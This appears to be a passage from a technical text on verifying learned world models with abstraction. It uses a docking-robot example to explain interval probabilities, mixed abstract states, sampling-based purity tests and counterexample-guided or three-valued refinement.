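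Nature can choose the probabilities once for the whole run or again at every step. If the intervals come from merging states, the robot may be in a different member at each visit, so a new choice each time is more realistic. If they come from limited data, as in the work by Nazeri and colleagues, the true probability may be fixed but unknown, which fits a single choice better. Hashemi and colleagues let nature choose again at every step because the fixed version is often intractable. The resulting bounds are still valid, since nature could repeat the same choice, but they can be wider.

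For example, suppose the robot crosses a slippery patch twice, and the probability p of slipping is between 0.1 and 0.9. If p is the same for both crossings, the probability of slipping the first time and not the second is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If p can be 0.9 for the first crossing and 0.1 for the second, the upper bound is 0.81. For plain reachability and reach-avoid formulas, the two bounds are equal because, as Fecher and colleagues point out, one fixed choice in each state is enough to produce the worst case.

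### Probabilities and unexplored states

The extra state that stands for everything unexplored kept G ¬hit from passing whenever the system could reach that state. With probabilities, the state widens the bounds only slightly if the system rarely reaches it.

Spieler, Hahn and Zhang (2014), in *Model Checking CSL for Markov Population Models*, use this for biological models with infinitely many states. They explore outwards from the starting states and mark every proposition as unknown in states at the border of the explored region. They stop when the probability of reaching the border is below a chosen accuracy ε. If all other labels are definite, the basic bound implies that the upper and lower bounds for a reachability formula differ by less than ε.

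This works less well for DreamerV3, which mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into each categorical variable. With 32 variables, at least one is drawn from the uniform part in more than a quarter of steps, and the probability of this happening at least once in ten steps is 96%. Most of these draws produce codes that would otherwise be unlikely, so a small explored region would give a very large gap.

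### Labelling a block with a frequency

The bounds for {4, 5} are wide because they don't account for how often the robot is in each member. One in ten visits to the block is a hit. If we label the block "hit with probability 0.1" and treat each visit as an independent random draw, the probability from state 1 is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is exactly right.

But the label depends on the policy that produced the data. Suppose the robot starts driving faster, and state 3 now leads to states 4 and 5 with probability 0.5 each. The true probability of a hit rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The model still gives 0.05, and checking its transitions would not reveal the error, because state 3 moves into {4, 5} with probability 1 both before and after the change. The range from 0 to 0.5 still contains the true probability.

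A frequency label can be wrong even if the policy stays the same. In the model with {2, 4, 5}, one visit in twenty is a hit, so the block gets the label 0.05. This label again gives the right answer from state 1. From state 3 the model also gives 0.05, but the true probability is 0.1. The estimate is too low because the frequency is an average over two routes into the block, and the route through state 2 never involves a hit. The robot would therefore appear to meet a 7% limit at state 3 when it actually exceeds it.

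Drawing labels independently at each step can also give the wrong probability when a run stays in a mixed block for several steps. Suppose a robot spends ten steps in a block that represents a corridor, and the floor is wet throughout in 10% of runs and dry throughout in the others. The probability of ever being on a wet floor is 0.1, but ten independent draws give 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65.

In that case the model overstates the risk, but for other requirements the same mistake makes it understate the risk. If the robot overheats after ten wet steps in a row, the true probability of overheating is 0.1, while the model gives 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. An engineer therefore cannot treat the frequency-based answer as either an upper or a lower bound.

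A frequency label gives exact probabilities if two conditions hold:

1. Whenever the system enters the block or stays in it for another step, the chance that its next state is a hit is the same, whichever state it comes from.
2. The members that are hits and the members that are not have the same probabilities of moving into each block.

The block {4, 5} meets both conditions under the original policy, because the robot can enter it only from state 3 and always leaves it for state 6. The block {2, 4, 5} violates the first condition, because the chance of a hit is 0 when the robot comes from state 1 and 0.1 when it comes from state 3. The corridor also violates the first condition, because a wet step always follows a wet step.

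An engineer who can establish both conditions knows enough to split the block into a part with hits and a part without. Splitting {4, 5} adds one state to the model and gives state 3 a 0.1 probability of moving to the hit part. Both parts then have definite labels, so an ordinary model checker can check the resulting model.

The split also works if the engineer knows only a range for the frequency. If state 3 leads to a hit with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 under every policy the robot might use, the probability of F hit from state 1 is between 0.025 and 0.1. The robot then passes a 10% limit and fails a 2% limit, while the 5% limit remains undecided. The faster driving style has a probability of 0.5, which is outside the assumed range, so the engineer would have to widen that range before allowing this style.

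## Finding mixed abstract states and deciding whether to split them

Splitting {4, 5} was easy because we knew the block was mixed and which member was the hit. In a trained model with thousands of blocks, an engineer first has to find the mixed ones. One logged hit and one logged safe state in the same block prove that it is mixed, if the logged labels are correct. It is harder to show that a block is *pure*, meaning that all its members have the same label, because this claim also covers members nobody has seen.

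### Bounding a classifier over a whole block

Suppose a classifier network predicts from a latent state whether *hit* is true. Tools for neural-network verification can bound the network's output over an entire block. The simplest method starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. If the final range lies on one side of the decision threshold, the classifier makes the same prediction everywhere in the block.

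The ranges are often too wide, because the method treats the units as if they varied independently. Take a single latent coordinate z and the classifier

c(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 0.2) − 0.3,

which predicts a hit if c(z) is positive. In the block from z = 0.2 to z = 1, c(z) is always −0.1. But the first term ranges from 0.2 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.8, so the method shows only that c(z) lies between −0.9 and 0.7. Cutting the block into ten equal pieces lowers the upper bound to −0.02 in each piece, which proves that the classifier never predicts a hit in the block. Only the proof needs these cuts, so the finite model can keep the block whole.

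The tool may also find two points with different predictions. If it runs out of time instead, the engineer can mark *hit* as unknown in that block and still use the results for the other blocks.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) takes this region-by-region approach to errors in learned dynamics. In one experiment, a network predicts the next 50 states of a system from its initial state. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, but the method found 29 counterexamples where the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. In under three minutes, the method certified the network as accurate on 99.03% of the domain. An engineer could keep using the model in the certified region and treat its predictions elsewhere as unknown.

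This kind of purity proof covers only the classifier's labels, so it cannot rule out a hit that the classifier mislabels as safe.

### Sampling a block

If an engineer draws 300 states from a block independently and all have the same label, then at most 1% of the block has a different label, with 95% confidence. If the share were larger, the chance that all 300 draws would miss it would be less than 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

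This is not enough for a model with many blocks. If 1,000 blocks each had a minority share of just over 1%, about 49 of them would pass by chance. To make the claim for all 1,000 blocks, the engineer can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them, which leaves 0.005% for each. The number of samples n must then satisfy 0.99^n ≤ 0.00005, so each block needs about 986 samples, roughly three times as many as before. These can take a long time to collect. If the robot visits a block once in 10,000 steps, 986 visits take nearly 10 million steps.

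The samples also have to be independent and new. A robot that stays in a block for ten steps does not provide ten independent samples, so it is safer to use one randomly chosen visit from each of many runs. If the engineer used the logged data to draw the borders between blocks, the blocks may be pure in those data for that reason alone, so the test needs fresh data.

The 1% refers to visits under the policy that produced the samples. For that policy, it can be used to bound the probability of ever hitting the wall inside a block, which is at most the average number of visits per run times the share of visits that are hits. If the robot visits a block 0.5 times per run on average and the block passes the test, the bound is 0.5%. Without the test, the engineer would have to count every visit as a possible hit, and the bound would be 50%.

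The result may not hold for another policy. Suppose the docking robot can choose its first move and always goes to state 2. Every visit to the block {2, 4, 5} is then to state 2, so even a million samples would contain no hit. If the robot later switches to state 3, one visit in ten is a hit. The earlier samples could not have shown this because the robot never reached states 4 and 5. A label-respecting abstraction requires *set-wise purity*, which applies to every member of the block, however rarely the robot visits it.

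Sampling latent vectors evenly from the block's region would cover more of it, but these vectors have no true labels. The engineer would have to label them with the classifier, so the result would again show only how the classifier labels the block.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

Some mixed or imprecise blocks have no effect on the requirement. Counterexample-guided refinement, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, uses the checker's false alarms to choose which blocks to split.

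We illustrate the steps on the docking robot's label partition, whose blocks are N = {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} and {6}. The requirement is G ¬hit, and we ignore probabilities.

1. *Abstract counterexample.* The checker finds a path through the blocks that violates the requirement, here N followed by {5}.
2. *Replay.* The algorithm starts with the members of the first block where a run can begin, which is only state 1. It computes their successors and keeps those in the next block of the path, then repeats this to the end. If the set never becomes empty, the counterexample is real.
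3. *Failure.* State 1 moves to states 2 and 3, and neither is in {5}. The set is empty, so the counterexample is *spurious*. The replay got no further than N, so N is the block to split.
4. *Split.* State 1 is a *dead end*, because the replay reaches it but cannot continue. State 3 is a *bad* state, because it has the transition into {5} but the replay did not reach it. The algorithm has to put them in different blocks. States 2 and 4 are *irrelevant* and can go with either.

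Clarke and colleagues' implementation keeps the irrelevant states with the bad ones, which gives the blocks {1} and {2, 3, 4}. The next counterexample is {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5}. The replay now produces the sets {1}, {2, 3} and {5}, so the violation is real, as the run 1, 3, 5 shows. The final model has four blocks, one fewer than the bisimulation quotient.

The size of the model depends on which blocks the irrelevant states go into. Clarke and colleagues describe a state by several variables and group the values of each variable, or cluster of related variables, separately. They prove that finding the split with the fewest new blocks is NP-hard in this setting, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist, although there is one when there are no irrelevant states. With their heuristic, three rounds of refinement were enough to expose a subtle error in a Fujitsu processor design with about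 500 latches.

A counterexample can also be a loop. In the original label partition, "the robot eventually docks on every run" failed because the model allowed a run to stay in N forever. N has four members, so a run that visits it five times in a row must repeat a state and could keep looping. The replay therefore needs at most five visits. Here it ends after the sets {1}, {2, 3} and {4} because no state in N can come next, so the loop is spurious. The algorithm first separates state 4 from the rest of N and then state 1 from states 2 and 3. The resulting model has no loop before the dock, so it satisfies the requirement.

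### Replaying when the labels or the world model may be wrong

Clarke and colleagues assume that all states in a block have the same truth values for the propositions in the formula, so a replay can fail only because of the transitions. If blocks can be mixed, the replay also has to check labels. Suppose the blocks are {1}, {3}, {2, 4, 5} and {6}, and a block is labelled *hit* if any of its members is a hit. The checker reports the path {1}, {2, 4, 5} as a violation of G ¬hit. The replay reaches state 2, but state 2 is not a hit. Splitting the block by label, into {2, 4} and {5}, fixes this.

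The replay can succeed in a learned world model and still fail in the real environment because the model predicts the wrong next state. Splitting blocks does not correct this. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, use such failures to improve the model. Their method learns a system's dynamics with a neural network and converts the result into formulas. It then searches for inputs that make the learned system violate a requirement and tries them on the original system. It reports violations that also occur in the original system and uses the spurious ones to refine the learned model. On a set of standard benchmarks, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer experiments on the original system than optimisation methods that do not model the dynamics. A search that finds no violations does not prove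 that the system is safe.

An engineer can therefore replay a counterexample first in the world model and then in the environment. If the replay fails in the world model, the abstract state should be split. If it fails only in the environment, that suggests an error in the dynamics or the encoder. When the environment is random, one failed replay is weak evidence. From state 3, the docking robot scrapes the wall one time in ten, so an engineer needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a scrape.

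### Splitting the block that caused an "unknown"

With three-valued labels, the checker may return "unknown" without a counterexample to replay. *A Game-Based Framework for CTL Counterexamples and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement* (Shoham and Grumberg, 2003) shows how to find the block responsible.

Their algorithm treats model checking as a game between a prover, who tries to show that the formula is true, and a refuter, who tries to show that it is false. Each position in the game pairs a block with a part of the formula. A player can win only by using must transitions, but can use may transitions to stop the other from winning. If neither player can force a win from a position, its value is unknown.

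The algorithm computes these values starting from the simplest parts of the formula. A *failure node* is a position that the algorithm marked unknown when it had not yet marked any of the positions after it unknown, so the uncertainty started there. The algorithm finds one by following unknown positions from the initial one.

In the docking model with {4, 5} merged, suppose the requirement is that the robot stays clear of the wall on every run. The search passes through states 1 and 3 and ends at the pair ({4, 5}, *clear*). This pair is unknown because of the block's own label, so the algorithm splits the block into {4}, which is clear, and {5}, which is not. In the new model, state 1 has a must transition to state 3, and state 3 has one to state 5, so the verdict changes from unknown to false. With probabilities restored, the bounds on the probability of F hit shrink from [0, 0.5] to exactly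 0.05, and the model has one more state.

A failure node can also result from transitions. In the label partition, the requirement is unknown at N because some members of N might move into {5}. Only state 3 does, so the algorithm separates it. In the next round it separates state 1, which can move to state 3. The resulting partition is {1}, {3}, {2, 4}, {5} and {6}, and the verdict is false. Counterexample-guided refinement needed only one split for the same verdict because a replay starts from the robot's actual initial state, whereas the three-valued method relies on "must" transitions, which have to hold for every member of a block.

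If no member of a block can make the suspicious may transition, one side of the proposed split is empty, and the algorithm deletes the transition instead of splitting the block. This step may not be possible for a learned model, because an engineer who knows only a range for each successor cannot always tell which members make the transition. The engineer may then have to cut the block into smaller pieces and recompute the ranges.

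Shoham and Grumberg keep every definite result from earlier rounds and recheck only the undecided part. Keeping those results matters because splitting can destroy must transitions. The earlier proof that the robot can dock without a hit relied on the must transition from {1, 3} to {2, 4}. After {2, 4} is split, state 1 can move only into {2} and state 3 only into {4}, so {1, 3} has no must transition to either block and the proof no longer works. Their later paper, *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, solves this with *hyper-transitions*, which lead to a set of blocks. Every member of {1, 3} can move into {2} or {4}, which is enough for the proof.

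For a finite original model, the refinement always ends with true or false. *Don't Know in the µ-Calculus* (Grumberg, Lange and colleagues, 2005) extends this guarantee to the μ-calculus. An engineer who gets the three-valued verdict from two ordinary checks lacks the record of failure nodes. *When Not Losing Is Better than Winning* (Grumberg, Lange and colleagues) addresses this by guiding the refinement with strategies that keep a player from losing, even if the player cannot win.

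### Refinement for piecewise affine systems

A block in a continuous latent space has infinitely many members, so an algorithm cannot sort them one by one. *Formal Analysis of Piecewise Affine Systems through Formula-Guided Refinement* (Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues, 2010) solved this for systems whose state space consists of polytopes, each with its own linear rule. A state x in polytope l moves to A_l x + b_l. The propositions identify which polytope the system is in, so every block is pure from the start and only the transitions need refining.

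The algorithm combines the finite model with an automaton for the LTL formula and sorts the combined states into three groups. From some, every run satisfies the formula, and from others, none does. The algorithm splits only the blocks in the third group, where both kinds of run are possible. It cuts such a block so that each piece leads to a single one of the block's old successors. If X is the block and X′ a successor, the piece is

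X ∩ A_l⁻¹(X′ − b_l),

which is again a polytope.

The algorithm aims for a partition in which the states in each block either all satisfy this one formula or all violate it. This is a weaker condition than bisimulation, so it can need fewer blocks, but the partition may be wrong for other formulas. Splitting can still go on forever, so the algorithm stops splitting a block once the largest ball that fits inside it is below a chosen size, even if the formula is still undecided for that block.

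Yordanov and colleagues tested this on two genes that suppress each other, a system that settles into one of two stable conditions. The initial model had nine blocks. The algorithm took under 20 seconds per requirement to find large regions from which the system certainly reaches one condition or the other, with an undecided strip between them.

A neural network with ReLU activations is also piecewise affine, so in principle the method applies to some learned dynamics. But a large network can have too many pieces to list, and the method needs every matrix A_l to be invertible, which training does not ensure. The method also assumes that each state has only one successor. In the docking robot, both a clean docking and a scrape are possible from state 3, so state 3 would remain in the third group however finely the algorithm cut the space.

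### When splitting stops helping

No partition can separate the situations in a mixed fibre, but it is hard to tell such a fibre from a block that is simply too large.

Cutting a mixed block into smaller pieces can show whether a straight border between the labels explains the mixing. If the engineer cuts a square block into a 10 × 10 grid, a straight border crosses at most 19 of the 100 pieces, so at least 81 contain only one label. If nearly all the pieces still contain both labels, a straight border cannot be the reason. The test needs plenty of data in each piece, because a piece with only one logged state always appears to have a single label.

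The engineer can also train two classifiers for *hit*, one on the latent states and one on the original observations, and compare them on new data. If only the classifier trained on observations works well, the encoder has probably discarded the relevant information, and retraining it may help. If both fail, the current observation probably does not show whether *hit* is true, and the encoder needs earlier observations or another sensor.

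For example, a single image may not show whether a wheel is rubbing against the wall, but several images may show the robot slowing down. The encoder in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) takes the entire history of observations and actions as input. But it is trained to predict the reward and the next latent state, so like other reward-based encoders, it may discard information about the rubbing unless the engineer adds the rubbing label as a prediction target.

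A longer history does not always reveal which state the system is in. The docking robot reaches both state 4 and state 5 from state 3, so its earlier positions are the same in both cases. Unless the scrape changes the observations, only a contact sensor can distinguish the two states. A label bit, as in the variational MDP, would then record the sensor's reading in the latent code.

### What each remedy costs

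Before changing the mixed block, the engineer can check whether it affects the verdict. For a limit on F hit, this takes two runs of the checker, one with the block counted as safe and one with it counted as a hit. Every other mixed block counts as a hit in both runs. If the robot passes both times, the block can stay as it is. If it fails both times, resolving this block alone will not be enough. If the verdict changes, resolving this block may be enough to settle the requirement.

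| Remedy | When it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split the block | The encoder separates the labels | More blocks, and new transitions into and out of them |
| Use a longer history | Earlier observations show the difference | A new encoder and a new finite model |
| Retrain with the label as a target | The observations show the difference | Labelled data, a new encoder and a new finite model |
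| Add a label bit | A program or sensor supplies the label at every step | Up to twice as many codes, and new transition probabilities |
| Accept "unknown" | The requirement passes or fails anyway | Wider bounds |
| Treat the block as unsafe | The robot can meet its goal without the block | Safe states that the robot can no longer use |

Splitting a mixed abstract state is usually the repair that takes the least computation, because it leaves the encoder and most of the finite model unchanged. Retraining the encoder can change which situation a latent vector represents, so the engineer has to recompute every transition and repeat every purity test. For the 26-dimensional robot that Reed and colleagues studied, training the encoder took about 8 minutes and learning the latent dynamics took another minute, but building the finite model took about 104 minutes. For a world model with hundreds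 of millions of parameters, training could take longer than building the finite model.

The last two remedies need no new training, but their drawbacks depend on the task. With a fixed policy and a 5% limit on hits, neither is enough for the docking robot, because the upper bound with {4, 5} merged is 0.5. If the robot can choose its first move, it can avoid the block by going to state 2. It then loses only whatever advantage the route through state 3 had, so a better encoder would be worth training only if that advantage were large.
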